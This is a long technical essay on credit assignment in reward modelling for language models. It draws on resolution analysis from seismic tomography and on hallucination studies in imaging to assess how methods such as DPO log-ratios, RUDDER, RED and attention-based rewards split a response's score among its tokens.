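The data can't determine the Earth's structure at a point, so Backus and Gilbert looked for local averages that the data can determine. Backus and Gilbert (1968) showed how to tell whether a set of measurements determines everything except fine detail, and how to find the shortest length it can resolve at each depth. Backus and Gilbert (1970) accounted for measurement error and found that a local average becomes less accurate as the region it covers shrinks. In *A computationally feasible approximate resolution matrix for seismic inverse problems*, Minkoff (1996) notes that solutions that aren't unique at any point may still have unique averages.

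UC San Diego's *A brief look at resolution analysis*, a set of lecture notes, derives the method. Suppose measurement i weights the unknown structure m(z) at depth z by a known function Gᵢ(z). Any weighted sum of the measurements is then an average of the structure:

Σ aᵢyᵢ = ∫ K(z) m(z) dz, where K(z) = Σ aᵢGᵢ(z).

K is the averaging kernel. The method chooses the multipliers aᵢ so that K has a total weight of 1 and concentrates near a target depth z₀. It measures the width of K by

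spread = 12 ∫ (z − z₀)² K(z)² dz,

which is exactly the width when K is a flat box centered on z₀. If the measurements have independent errors with variances σᵢ², the variance of the average is Σ aᵢ²σᵢ². Making the spread small usually requires large multipliers of opposite sign, and these magnify the errors. The method therefore minimizes

cos α × spread + w sin α × variance,

where w puts the two quantities on a similar scale. An angle α of 0° gives the sharpest kernel and 90° the least noisy one. In practice, a geophysicist can fix an acceptable error, say half a percent, and adjust α until the average meets it.

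The citation example involves the same trade-off. With 1,000 evenly matched comparisons, a trainer could try to estimate the weight for citations alone or accept an average that includes some of the weight for quotation marks.

| Share of citations | Share of quotation marks | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.03 |

The middle row is almost exactly what the ridge estimate computes. Ridge regression makes this trade implicitly and presents the result as the weight for citations, whereas Backus and Gilbert's method identifies the result as an average and reports its kernel. Doing this for a large model takes a lot of computing, so few people had mapped the resolution of a complete global model before Freissler, Schuberth and Zaroli (2024) did so with a modern variant of the method.

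Token rewards averaged over phrases or reasoning steps should likewise be estimated more reliably than the rewards of single tokens. Averaging does not increase the error from noise, because the standard error of an average is never larger than the average standard error of its parts. The standard error of the average can be far smaller when the features in a phrase usually occur together, as citations and quotation marks do.

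Non-uniqueness imposes a different limit. In any weighted sum of returns on a bare prefix tree, the weight on the edge into a prefix equals the total weight on the edges out of it. The rows of the resolution matrix follow this rule. For example, the row for the opening a puts 2/3 on the edge into that prefix and 1/3 on each continuation. When responses have equal lengths, every position therefore gets the same total weight, and no kernel with a total weight of 1 can concentrate on one part of the response.

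Grouping tokens still removes some of the ambiguity, because potential shaping inside a phrase cancels when we add up its token rewards. For a single response of 500 tokens in 20 sentences, the return leaves 499 token rewards free to vary but only 19 sentence rewards. To determine those 19, we need either rewards that are shared across responses or judgments of individual sentences.

### Checkerboard tests

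Seismic tomography uses the travel times of earthquake waves, or of background vibrations, to map how fast waves move through different parts of the Earth. The models are often too large for seismologists to compute the resolution matrix, so they test their method on a made-up Earth instead. They calculate the travel times it would produce along the real paths, apply their usual method to those times, and compare the resulting map with the made-up Earth. The most common choice is a checkerboard of fast and slow patches.

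Rawlinson and Spakman tested this practice on an artificial region with many crossing paths in the northwest and mostly one-directional paths in the southeast. The method recovered a fine checkerboard well in the northwest but smeared it along the northwest–southeast diagonal elsewhere. When they used isolated spikes of the same size instead, the spikes near the edge of the well-recovered region were smeared too. In the checkerboard, neighboring patches of opposite sign had hidden this smearing. The method partly recovered most spikes in the southeast, but it stretched some to five or six times their width, in directions that varied with the local paths.

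Spike tests also take little computing time. With 3,844 unknowns, computing the full resolution matrix took about 12 minutes, while a test with many spikes took about 8 seconds.

A checkerboard test can mislead even when it recovers the pattern perfectly. Rawlinson and Spakman recount a case that Lévêque, Rivera and Wittlinger constructed in 1993, in which the data recovered a fine checkerboard exactly, but a coarse one, with the same ray paths, lay almost entirely in the null space. Data that can show small features therefore can't always show large ones, though many people would assume they can.

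A test on the two-token tree can mislead in the same way. If the planted rewards are +1 on every second-position a, −1 on every second-position b and 0 on the openings, the smallest-norm solution recovers them exactly. If they are instead +1 on the opening a, −1 on both of its continuations and 0 elsewhere, all the returns are zero, so the smallest-norm solution is zero everywhere.

On larger trees, even spike tests can mislead. Suppose someone has scored every two-token response from a vocabulary of 50,000. A spike planted on any single token is recovered at more than 99.99 percent of its size, so every spike test looks nearly perfect. But suppose the judge gives nothing for a certain first token and 1 point for whatever token follows it. The smallest-norm solution puts nearly the whole point on the first token, because one large reward has a smaller sum of squares than 50,000 rewards of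 the same size. Testing one spike at a time misses this error because each spike leaks only a tiny amount onto the first token, and the error appears only when the leaks from 50,000 spikes add up.

Rawlinson and Spakman conclude that such tests can detect a lack of resolution but can't prove that resolution is good. They recommend using test patterns of many sizes and warn against testing a method on its own output. A reconstruction has already lost whatever the method can't recover, so the method reproduces it almost unchanged, or exactly if it is the smallest-norm solution. If a team generated artificial judgments from its fitted token rewards and recovered the same rewards from those judgments, it would have learned nothing about the judge.

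### Planting token rewards

Reward modelers can run the equivalent test on their own data. They keep the real prompts, responses and pairings, but replace the judgments with ones simulated from known token rewards. They then train exactly as before, with the same penalties and stopping rule, and compare the recovered rewards with the known ones. The differences show how the method smears credit across tokens on that dataset.

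Several of the seismologists' variations would be useful here:

- Planting no rewards at all and labeling the pairs by coin flips, or shuffling the real labels among the pairs, shows how much apparent token credit comes from noise.
- Comparing noise-free judgments with noisy ones separates poor resolution from noise.
- Deleting a feature from the fitted rewards, then generating new judgments and refitting, shows whether the method invents that feature. Seismologists do this with slabs of sinking crust. A trainer could set the fitted penalty on "Great question!" to zero and see whether it comes back.

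A neural reward model's response to one pattern may depend on what else it has learned. Seismologists have a similar problem because seismic waves bend toward fast rock, so a strong test pattern changes the wave paths. In Rawlinson and Spakman's tests, tracing new paths through the checkerboard produced much more diagonal smearing than keeping the paths from the reconstruction from real data. One remedy is to add a small test pattern to the fitted model and look only at the change it causes. For a reward model, that means adding a small test reward to the fitted returns, generating new judgments, retraining and subtracting the original fit.

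### False detail in the null space

Blur in an image is easy to see, but reconstruction methods that learn from examples can instead fill the gaps with sharp, realistic detail. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling et al., 2026) cites a clinical study of Deep Resolve Boost, a deep-learning system for faster MRI scans. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5 percent of cases, yet 84.8 percent of the accelerated sequences contained new artifacts. Some of these artifacts could be mistaken for lesions, which other scans of the same patients ruled out.

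A good fit to the measurements doesn't rule out false detail. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) distinguishes visible artifacts from details that look reasonable on their own but disagree with the true image, and notes that the misfit to the data does not directly measure either.

Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, define this kind of error with the null space. They split every image into a part that the data determine stably and a null part, which includes patterns with very small singular values. Each part has its own map of errors:

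- **The measurement-space map** subtracts the stable solution calculated directly from the data from the measured part of the reconstruction. It doesn't require the true image.
- **The null-space map** subtracts the true null part from the reconstructed one, wherever the reconstructed null part isn't zero. It requires the true image.

The two-step proof illustrates this for token rewards. Suppose the grader rewards only the correct second step, but a method assigns the point to the opening and subtracts it after a mistake.

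| Token reward | Grader | Method | Part the scores determine | Null-space map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a first | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| a after a | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | −1 |
| b after a | 0 | −1 | −1/3 | −1 |

The part that the scores determine is the same for the grader and the method, so the measurement-space map is zero. All of the error is in the null-space map and takes the form of potential shaping with Φ(a) = 1.

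By this definition, the smallest-norm solution contains no hallucinations, because its null part is zero. It can still be wrong, since the true null part may be nonzero. Bhadra and colleagues make the same point about images.

They simulated MRI scans that kept a third of the usual measurements. They trained a U-Net, a common type of image-processing network, on 2,500 scans of adult brains and tested it on 69 adult scans and 69 scans of children from an epilepsy study, made on different machines. They also tested two methods that used no training images: a total-variation penalty and the deep image prior, which fits an untrained network to each scan. The table gives the median similarity to the true image within the regions where each method's null-space errors were largest. A value of 1 means the images are identical in those regions.

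| Test images | U-Net | Total variation | Deep image prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Children | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

On adult scans, the U-Net had learned how to fill in the missing data and did clearly better than the other two methods. On children's scans, it lost most of that advantage and produced some distinct structures that appeared in neither the true image nor the other two reconstructions. A reward model trained on one kind of question could similarly apply the patterns of credit it learned there to another kind, though we can't infer how large the effect would be in text from its size in brain scans.

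The null-space maps also separated two causes of error. One false structure appeared with all three methods but not in these maps, because it came from a distortion the researchers had added to the measurements. An ordinary error map would not have distinguished it from the invented detail.

*CHEM* (2025) points out that calculating a null-space map requires a singular value decomposition or a pseudoinverse of the forward map. This is feasible for a table of token features, but a large neural reward model has no such fixed table. The need for the true rewards is a greater obstacle, since nobody has them outside artificial tests.

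### How much detail a method can invent

Iagaru and colleagues derive limits on false detail that don't require knowing the true image in each case. Their feasible set contains all the realistic images that could have produced a given measurement with noise of at most ε. If a method's output fits the data to within ε, any false detail it adds changes the noise-free measurements by at most 2ε and is no larger than the distance between the two most different images in the feasible set. If such a method returns a single answer, it will also add false detail of any size up to half that distance for some true image in the set.

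In the two-step proof, suppose we know that every token reward lies between −1 and 1. The scores then allow any reward from 0 to 1 for the correct opening. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is 1/2, which may still be wrong by 1/2. For the opening b, the scores allow any reward from −1 to 1, so even the best estimate may be wrong by 1. A better algorithm can't reduce these worst-case errors without more informative judgments or a justified extra assumption.

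To estimate the size of a feasible set, Iagaru and colleagues search a collection of images for those that fit the same measurement and record the largest difference between any two. A trainer could similarly fit many reward models with different penalties and starting points, keep those that explain the judgments about equally well, and record how much they disagree about each token. Both procedures can underestimate the range, because the images or models collected may not include the two that differ most. Wide disagreement about a token shows that the judgments don't determine its reward, but agreement may mean only that the models share a bias. The 2ε limit is harder to apply to reward models, because a Bradley–Terry judge has some probability of making any mistake, so its noise has no maximum.

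### Unstable reconstructions

Invented detail can also be sensitive to tiny changes in the input. In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019) tested six neural networks for MRI and X-ray tomography. They searched for tiny changes to an image, or to its measurements, that would alter the reconstruction as much as possible. Barely visible changes produced severe artifacts in three of the MRI networks and moderate instability in one of the tomography networks. The same changes hardly affected established methods based on sparsity.

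The team also added small card symbols and letters to the images, as stand-ins for a tumor. A tomography network trained only on pictures of ellipses lost them completely, but the network called Deep MRI, one of the three most sensitive to tiny changes, reproduced them well. A third test supplied more measurements than the networks had trained on. Three networks got worse, one stopped improving, and only Deep MRI improved as expected. (The sixth couldn't accept a different number of measurements.)

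Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, questioned the comparison because Antun and colleagues had tested the older methods on worst-case changes designed for the networks. Genzel's team also designed worst-case changes for total variation, and trained more than 25 networks with noise added to the measurements. In every setting they tested, they found networks at least as robust as total variation. Networks trained on noise-free measurements could become unstable at higher noise levels, but adding random noise during training largely prevented this.

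They suspected that the networks in the earlier tests had not trained on noisy data. That can't be the whole explanation, because Antun and colleagues report that the training data for AUTOMAP, one of the three most unstable networks, did contain white noise. The evidence supports the conclusion that some learned methods are badly unstable and that common training choices can prevent instability in others, which is narrower than either paper's title suggests.

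*The troublesome kernel* (2020) explains why the risk exists. When the difference between two signals is close to the null space, their data are nearly the same, so a method that recovers both accurately must turn a tiny change in the data into a large change in its answer. A method that avoids this must recover at least one of them badly. Consistent with this trade-off, *Deep neural networks can stably solve high-dimensional, noisy, non-linear inverse problems* (2022) finds that networks can be very robust when noise is high, but often can't produce highly accurate solutions when there is even a little noise.

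Stability therefore doesn't prevent false detail. Iagaru and colleagues prove that a method whose output hardly changes across the possible noise must produce false detail for some true images, and that training with added noise doesn't prevent this. For example, the smallest-norm solution on a prefix tree is stable but still misplaces credit.

These imaging tests give new measurements to a trained network. With token rewards, the judgments are the measurements and training is the reconstruction, so the equivalent test changes some training labels and refits the model. In the citation example with 1,000 evenly matched comparisons, reversing ten random labels would typically change the difference between the two weights by about 0.2. Reversing the ten most influential labels could change it by about 1.5, enough to turn weights of (1, 0) into roughly (0.25, 0.75), while their sum would barely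 change. The ridge penalty used earlier would halve both changes in the difference. Genzel and colleagues also found a gap between the effects of random and worst-case noise, for total variation as well as for networks, so the gap isn't specific to deep learning.

### Learning only the missing part

Some newer methods separate the data from the learned detail by design. A null-space network first calculates the stable solution, then asks a neural network for a correction and keeps only the part of the correction that lies in the null space:

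x̂ = H⁺y + (I − H⁺H) N(H⁺y),

where H is the forward map, H⁺ its pseudoinverse and N the network. The correction can't change the fit to the data.

*NPN* (Jacome, Gualdrón-Hurtado and colleagues, 2025) learns only a chosen part of the null space. In MRI this is a set of frequencies that the scanner skipped, and in tomography a set of angles it didn't use. A network learns to predict these missing measurements from the actual ones, and a penalty pulls the reconstruction toward the prediction. The paper reports better reconstructions in five kinds of imaging problem. In a small geometric example with training points inside a circle and test points well outside it, the method's error grew only slightly, while the error of a network predicting the whole signal grew drastically.

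On a prefix tree with scored responses, the null space is potential shaping, so the equivalent network would only need to predict Φ(s) for each prefix. Its output could move credit along a response but could never change a return. The added assumption would be easy to inspect, since anyone could print Φ and see how much credit the network had moved and where. But the imaging methods learn from complete images, which a hospital can get by scanning for longer, whereas collecting more scores of whole responses would not reveal a judge's true token rewards. A trainer would need judges who mark individual steps, or would have to choose a target such as the policy's expected return, which turns the recovered rewards into advantages.

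### Predictions for token rewards

The seismology and imaging papers tested nothing on text, but they suggest five predictions that someone could check on a language model.

| Prediction | Test |
|---|---|
| **Smearing.** Credit for one token spreads to tokens that usually accompany it, and can appear with the opposite sign on alternatives. | Plant a reward on one kind of token and record where it returns. |
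| **Prior-driven detail.** Where judgments leave a reward open, the penalty, architecture or starting model decides it. | Fit the same judgments with different choices and compare the token rewards. |
| **Sensitivity.** Changing a few judgments can move credit between features that usually occur together. | Reverse a few labels, both random and influential ones, and refit. |
| **Good fit, wrong places.** A model can predict judgments accurately with badly wrong token rewards. | Compare held-out accuracy with the error in planted rewards. |
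| **Better averages.** Estimates for phrases or steps are more accurate than those for tokens. | Measure the error in planted rewards at each level. |

Smearing and prior-driven detail should occur even with perfect judgments, but how sensitive the rewards are to errors in the judgments depends on the penalty. A strong penalty makes the rewards steadier but more dependent on its assumption, so a trainer who sees stable token rewards across repeated runs should check how much they change when the penalty changes. The last prediction is the least certain for ordinary text, where shaping can still change the rewards at phrase boundaries unless responses share rewards.

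### When the forward map is a guess

Tomographers know the forward map from physics, at least approximately, whereas reward modelers assume it. This matters because the resolution matrix and planted-reward tests use the same forward map to create the data and to interpret them. Rawlinson and Spakman warn that such tests ignore errors in the theory itself, which could significantly affect the results.

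The earlier fit of the two-step proof, with one reward for each vocabulary item, fails badly in this way. Its resolution matrix is the identity, so it recovers every planted pattern of per-item rewards exactly. Yet it gives partial credit to a proof with one mistake, which the grader never does. The resolution test could not detect that the grader doesn't add up per-item rewards.

Seismologists have the same problem on a smaller scale. They often treat waves as thin rays, but they can compare the results with a fuller simulation of the wave equation. Rawlinson and Spakman also created test data from patterns with sharper edges than their fitted model could represent, and the recovered patterns were visibly worse. Reward modelers can run a similar test by generating judgments from a judge who doesn't follow the assumed rule, for instance one who fails any response with even one serious error,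 and checking what an additive model recovers from them.

They can also test the assumption that rewards carry over between contexts on real judges. They would collect judgments of all four versions of a response in which two sentences can each be improved separately. If each sentence has a fixed reward, improving the first should raise the return by the same amount whether or not the second has been improved. This fails in the two-step proof, where correcting the first step raises the score by 1 if the second is correct and by 0 if it isn't. The test can't rule out a tree with a separate reward for every token in every context, because such a tree can fit any result. In tomography, physics justifies the assumption, since a piece of rock has much the same effect on every wave that crosses it in a given direction. Nothing comparable guarantees that a sentence is worth the same in two different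 answers.

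## Assumptions built into methods that assign token rewards

Even unlimited judgments of whole responses leave a free number, the potential Φ, at every unfinished prefix. A method that outputs one set of token rewards has to set all those numbers. Some methods derive them from a model's token probabilities or from predictions of the final score. Others push rewards toward being even, base them on attention weights, or use another language model's assessment. Each choice biases credit toward certain patterns, and we can often work out the bias before running any experiment.

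The table applies five rules to the two-step proof, in which only the response aa earns a point. All rewards after an opening b are 0. The last column gives the sum of the token rewards along each response.

| Rule | a first | a after a | b after a | b first | Totals for aa; ab; ba or bb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on the last token | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1; 0; 0 |
| Smallest norm | 1/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 0 | 1; 0; 0 |
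| Advantages, uniform policy | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0.75; −0.25; −0.25 |
| Log-ratios, β = 1, uniform reference | 0.263 | 0.380 | −0.620 | −0.357 | 0.643; −0.357; −0.357 |
| Even spreading, averaged over responses | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.75; 0.25; 0 |

Every rule except even spreading gives aa exactly 1 more than the other three responses, so comparisons can't distinguish these four rules. Advantages and log-ratios lower all the totals by a constant, which doesn't affect comparisons. Even spreading puts ab 0.25 above ba and bb, although the grader gave all three the same score.

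The four rules that fit still disagree about the mistake after a correct first step. Its reward ranges from 0 to −0.620.

### The log-ratio reward

Rafailov and colleagues showed that a policy trained by direct preference optimization (DPO) implies a reward for every token, even though DPO fits no separate reward model. The derivation works backward from the ends of the prefix tree.

The training objective is the expected return minus β times a penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually the model before preference training. For each token the penalty is log(π(w|s) / π_ref(w|s)), where π is the policy and π_ref the reference. Let V*(s) be the highest value of this objective that any policy can achieve from prefix s onward, with V* = 0 for a complete response. Choosing token w at prefix s is worth r(s, w) + V*(sw) before the penalty. The policy that maximizes the average of this quantity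 minus the penalty is

π*(w|s) = π_ref(w|s) · exp((r(s, w) + V*(sw) − V*(s)) / β).

The probabilities must sum to 1, which gives

V*(s) = β log Σ_w π_ref(w|s) · exp((r(s, w) + V*(sw)) / β).

Taking logarithms of the first equation and multiplying by β gives

β log(π*(w|s) / π_ref(w|s)) = r(s, w) + V*(sw) − V*(s).

The left side is the log-ratio reward, which anyone with both models can compute. The right side is the judge's token reward plus potential shaping with Φ = V*. The right side is also an optimal advantage, which is the value of taking w and then continuing optimally, minus the best value at s. The V* terms cancel along a complete response except at the prompt, so the log-ratios add up to R − V*(prompt).

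In the two-step proof with β = 1 and a uniform reference, V* is log((e + 1)/2) = 0.620 after an opening a, 0 after an opening b, and log((e + 3)/4) = 0.357 at the prompt. The opening a therefore gets 0.620 − 0.357 = 0.263, and the second a gets 1 − 0.620 = 0.380.

Comparisons of whole responses leave one number undetermined at each unfinished prefix, including the prompt itself. Log-ratio rewards must also satisfy one equation at each of these prefixes, because the policy's next-token probabilities sum to 1. There are as many equations as undetermined numbers, so exactly one set of log-ratio rewards fits unlimited comparisons. These equations come from defining rewards as logarithms of probability ratios, not from the judge.

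Rafailov and colleagues prove that log-ratios can represent every reward function consistent with the Bradley–Terry model, up to shaping. They conclude that DPO always fits an optimal advantage function for some reward. The same is true of any language model, even one with random weights, because its log-ratios are the optimal advantages for a reward equal to those log-ratios. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a particular model has assigned credit correctly, which they note depends on the training data. If a prefix appears in no comparison, how the network generalizes determines the reward.

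The result also depends on β and on the reference model, as the next table shows for the same grader.

| β | Reference model | a first | a after a | b after a | b first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | Uniform | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| 1 | Uniform | 0.263 | 0.380 | −0.620 | −0.357 |
| 0.1 | Uniform | 0.069 | 0.069 | −0.931 | −0.861 |
| 1 | Picks a nine times in ten | 0.063 | 0.065 | −0.935 | −0.872 |

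When β is very large, the log-ratios equal the reference model's ordinary advantages. With a small β or a good reference model, correct steps get almost no credit and mistakes get nearly all the blame.

The sign of a log-ratio can also mislead, because a good token may have a negative one. The log-ratio's expected value under the reference model is never positive, and it is negative wherever training has changed the probabilities. In the uniform example with β = 1, it is −0.12 after the opening a. Rafailov and colleagues use this property to explain why DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred responses when the reference model was first fine-tuned on them.

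### Reinforced Token Optimization

Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, use these log-ratios as rewards for a second round of training. Their method, Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), first trains a DPO model and then trains a new policy π with PPO, using the token reward

β₁ log(π_dpo(w|s) / π_ref(w|s)) − β₂ log(π(w|s) / π_ref(w|s)).

The last token also receives β₃ times the score that a separate reward model gives the whole response.

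RTO uses the DPO policy in place of the unknown optimal policy π*. If that substitution were exact and the reward model matched the judge, the total would be (β₁/β + β₃)R minus a constant for the prompt. This would count the return R twice, which doesn't change how responses rank but makes the drift penalty relatively weaker. If the DPO model and the reward model disagree, the total is a weighted sum of two different estimates and may not match either. Zhong and colleagues include the reward model's score because it helps keep responses from becoming extremely long or short.

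Without that extra score, the best policy under the RTO reward would be the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by (π_dpo/π_ref) raised to the power β₁/β₂, then rescaled. When β₁ = β₂, this is the DPO policy. So at the optimum, dense log-ratio rewards alone can improve on the DPO model only by strengthening or weakening its preferences. Any other gain has to come from the whole-response score or from the way training falls short of the optimum.

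Zhong and colleagues use a search problem to argue for token rewards. The judge is a strong language model, each token's reward is its log-probability under that model, and the learner looks for the response with the highest total reward. With a vocabulary of V tokens and responses of length T, a learner that sees only totals must try all V^T responses, while one that sees token rewards needs to try at most V^(ξ+1), provided that some response has probability at least V^(−ξ). If V = 2, T = 20 and ξ = 3, the first learner must try 1,048,576 responses and the second at most 16. Token rewards shorten the search because log-probabilities are never positive, so the learner can discard all continuations of a prefix once the prefix's running total falls low enough.

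This is a good reason to collect real token rewards when a judge can provide them, but it doesn't apply to rewards calculated from whole-response comparisons, as RTO's are.

The proof that RTO learns efficiently covers a version of the algorithm that assumes rewards are linear in known features and lowers each token's estimated reward in proportion to its uncertainty. Its estimates are therefore close to the worst case where the comparisons provide little information about a feature. The practical version uses the DPO network's estimate without this deduction.

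### Changes in the predicted return

Another way to set Φ is to predict the final score after every token and reward the token for the change in the prediction. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, developed this for games and other tasks with delayed rewards. If g(s) is the return predicted at prefix s, the token reward is

g(sw) − g(s).

Suppose g is the expected return under the policy that wrote the responses. In the two-step proof with a uniform policy, g is 0.25 at the prompt, 0.5 after a, and 1 after aa. The change in g at each token is then that token's advantage in the first table. RUDDER gives the opening token its whole prediction, without subtracting the prediction at the prompt. Its rewards are therefore 0.5 for a first, 0 for b first, 0.5 for a after a, and −0.5 for b after a. These add up exactly to the grader's scores.

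Even when the predictor is imperfect, the rewards still add up to the actual return, because RUDDER adds a final correction equal to the actual return minus the sum of the token rewards.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that with exact predictions, the expected sum of all later rewards is zero at every step. A trainer can then weight each token by its own reward alone. Under other kinds of shaping, doing so could send training in the wrong direction. The proof applies only to the policy whose returns the predictor estimates. As that policy improves, its expected returns change, so RUDDER keeps training the predictor.

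If the prediction at prefix s is off by e(s), the reward for the next token w is off by e(sw) − e(s). This error is potential shaping with Φ = e, so it doesn't change which policy is best, but it can give a large reward to a token that makes no difference to the expected result. If errors at neighboring prefixes are independent with variance v, the error in a token reward has variance 2v. If their correlation is 0.95, that variance falls to 0.1v. Arjona-Medina and colleagues chose an LSTM, a network that carries an internal memory from step to step, partly because its consecutive errors tend to be highly correlated.

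RUDDER also addresses a problem it calls explaining away. If late states contain everything that happened earlier, a predictor can estimate the return from the last state alone and ignore the early action that caused it. A prefix is an extreme case because it contains the whole text so far. RUDDER counters this by giving the predictor only the difference between consecutive steps as input and by training it to predict the return at every step.

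*RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies the same subtraction to an ordinary reward model with no further training. The reward for a token is the model's score for the text up to and including it, minus the score for the text before it. The token rewards in a response add up to the full score minus the score of the prompt alone, and subtracting the prompt's score doesn't change how responses to the same prompt rank.

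RED assumes that a reward model trained on complete responses also gives sensible scores to fragments, but Rashid and colleagues proved that such a model can give prefixes arbitrary scores. If it scored every unfinished text 0, RED would put all the reward on the last token. If it scored the prefix "a" at 100, RED would give that prefix about 100 points and subtract them at the next token. The token rewards would add up to the correct total in both cases, so a correct total is no evidence that the individual rewards are right. We should expect RED's rewards to reflect how the reward model scores truncated text. For example, if the model gives unfinished sentences lower scores, RED would reward the token that completes each sentence.

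Li and colleagues correctly describe their rewards as potential shaping. When they added random noise to the token rewards while keeping each response's total fixed, RED still did better than training on the undivided score. This suggests that training can work even when credit is badly misplaced, and so that RED's success is not evidence that its credit is accurate. A reward model trained to predict the expected final score from each prefix, like Nikulkov's, would be a better starting point because the differences between successive predictions would then estimate advantages.

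### Even spreading and randomized return decomposition

The simplest dense reward divides a response's score equally among its T tokens. For a single response, this is the smallest-norm set of rewards that sums to the score. But the same token in the same context can get different rewards in different responses. In the two-step proof, the first a gets 0.5 in aa and 0 in ab.

The last row of the first table gives each token a single reward by averaging over all the responses that contain it. On a prefix tree with responses of equal length, that average is the token's Q-value divided by T, so a policy that maximizes the sum of these rewards can choose the wrong opening, as in the example from Jia and colleagues. The averages also hide mistakes. In the two-step proof, the b that spoils a correct opening receives no penalty.

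Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, connect even spreading with least squares. They call the task of splitting returns ill-posed because there are far fewer scores than steps. Instead of adding up the predicted rewards for a whole response, as ordinary least squares does, their method samples K of the T steps and scales up their sum by T/K:

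average of (R − (T/K) Σ_sampled r̂)².

They sample to save computation, but sampling also adds a penalty. The expected loss equals the ordinary least-squares loss plus

T² × (variance of r̂ within the response) × (1/K) × (1 − (K − 1)/(T − 1)).

When K = T, the penalty is zero. When K = 1 and all responses have the same length, the best solution is averaged even spreading. For a 500-token response, the factor multiplying the variance is about 24,500 when K = 10 and about 501 when K = 250. At K = 250, the penalty is almost exactly the sum of squared differences between the token rewards and their mean. The sample size K therefore controls both the amount of computation and how even the rewards are.

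Suppose one token determines a response's score and the model can't assign credit to any other token. The randomized loss then recovers only K/T of that token's reward, or 2 percent with K = 10 and T = 500. A flexible network can reach a lower loss by spreading the credit over the rest of the response. Either way, the method will tend to understate the reward of a single decisive token, such as a misplaced "not". The variance doesn't depend on word order, so unlike a total-variation penalty, it doesn't favor spreading credit to neighboring tokens.

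When K is below T, the method gives up some accuracy in the totals to make the rewards more even. As the weight of the same variance penalty approaches zero, the totals in the two-step proof become exact and the rewards approach 1/4 for a as the first token, 3/4 for a after a, −1/4 for b after a, and 0 for b as the first token. These rewards are close to the smallest-norm solution and differ from it only because the method penalizes unevenness instead of size.

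Ren and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots, which visit similar states many times, whereas long prefixes rarely recur in text.

### Dividing the score of a finished response

Several methods start from one complete response and split its score into shares. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take the shares from the reward model's attention weights, the numbers that determine how much each position contributes to the network's final calculation. Token i receives

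αᵢ × R,

where αᵢ is the weight on that token in the last layer, averaged over the layer's attention heads and rescaled so that the response's weights sum to 1. The total is therefore R. A trainer can also mix these rewards with the usual last-token reward in any proportion without changing the total.

Assigning token rewards by attention weight assumes that attention measures contribution. But a transformer multiplies each attention weight by a vector of values, so a token's contribution depends on both. In a simplified model, a token with 90 percent of the attention and a value worth 0.1 points contributes 0.09 points, while a token with 10 percent of the attention and a value worth 9.1 points contributes 0.91. Chen and colleagues also note in S2T-RLHF that attention may not reflect what a token causes.

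The weights are never negative, so all tokens in a response get rewards with the same sign. Chan and colleagues list this as a limitation, because the method can't reward the good parts of a response while penalizing the bad ones. Bradley–Terry scores also have no natural zero, since adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the comparisons they produce. If we subtract 0.5 from every score in the two-step proof, ab scores −0.5 and its correct first step gets a negative reward. If we add 0.5 instead, its mistake gets a positive reward.

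Chan and colleagues offer a proof that their rewards are a form of potential-based shaping and so leave the optimal policy unchanged. Their potential is the final score times the attention accumulated so far. But a valid potential depends only on the prefix, and both the score and the accumulated attention also depend on the rest of the response. Changing the next token can change the score and all the attention weights, including those on earlier tokens.

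Dividing a response's score among its tokens by attention can reverse an update even when the token rewards add up to the correct score. Suppose two alternative last tokens follow the same prefix. One gets 10 percent of the attention and completes a response that scores 1, while the other gets 50 percent and completes a response that scores 0.6. Their rewards are 0.1 and 0.3, so training favors the worse response. Averaging these rewards with the full response scores, as if each last token had received all the credit, gives 0.55 and 0.45 and restores the right order. Other methods that divide the score of a finished response carry the same risk, since a token's share can depend on the text after it.

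**Shapley values** come from cooperative game theory. To calculate a token's value, we add the response's tokens in every possible order, record how much the score changes when we add that token, and average the changes. According to Chen and colleagues, SCAR, by Cao and colleagues (2025), applies this idea to reward-model scores. Exact Shapley values add up to the full response's score minus the score with every token missing.

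The method needs a score for text with arbitrary tokens removed, and the result depends on what fills the gaps. If an incomplete proof scores 0, each step of aa gets 0.5 and each step of ab gets 0. If a uniform random choice fills each gap, each step of aa gets 0.375, while ab gets 0.125 for its correct opening and −0.375 for its mistake. The second convention can assign negative reward to one part of a response and positive reward to another, which attention shares can't do. But it gives the opening step "a" different rewards in aa and ab. The reward model may also never have trained on text with missing words. With 500 tokens there are 2^500 possible subsets, so any practical version has to approximate.

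S2T-RLHF uses **sentence-then-token allocation**. For each sentence, the method creates up to three variants, each with one token deleted, and records how each deletion changes the response's score and the sentence's embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning). Ridge regression turns these changes into an influence vector for each sentence. The regression has at most three measurements per sentence, while the embedding typically has thousands of entries. It is therefore itself a badly underdetermined inverse problem, and its penalty largely determines the result.

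A rule based on Nash bargaining, a way of dividing a joint gain fairly, then sets the sentences' shares. If the influence vectors are perpendicular, each share is proportional to the vector's length, so two sentences with vectors of length 3 and 1 get three quarters and one quarter of the score. Reversing a vector, which corresponds to a sentence that hurts the response instead of helping it, leaves the shares unchanged, so an influential mistake in a well-scored response can earn more than a harmless sentence.

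Within each sentence, a small network assigns nonnegative weights that sum to 1. The rewards on paper add up to the response's score. In training, Chen and colleagues use them differently, multiplying the whole response's advantage A by a limited factor:

A_t = A × [(1 − λ) + λ · clip(w_t / w̄)].

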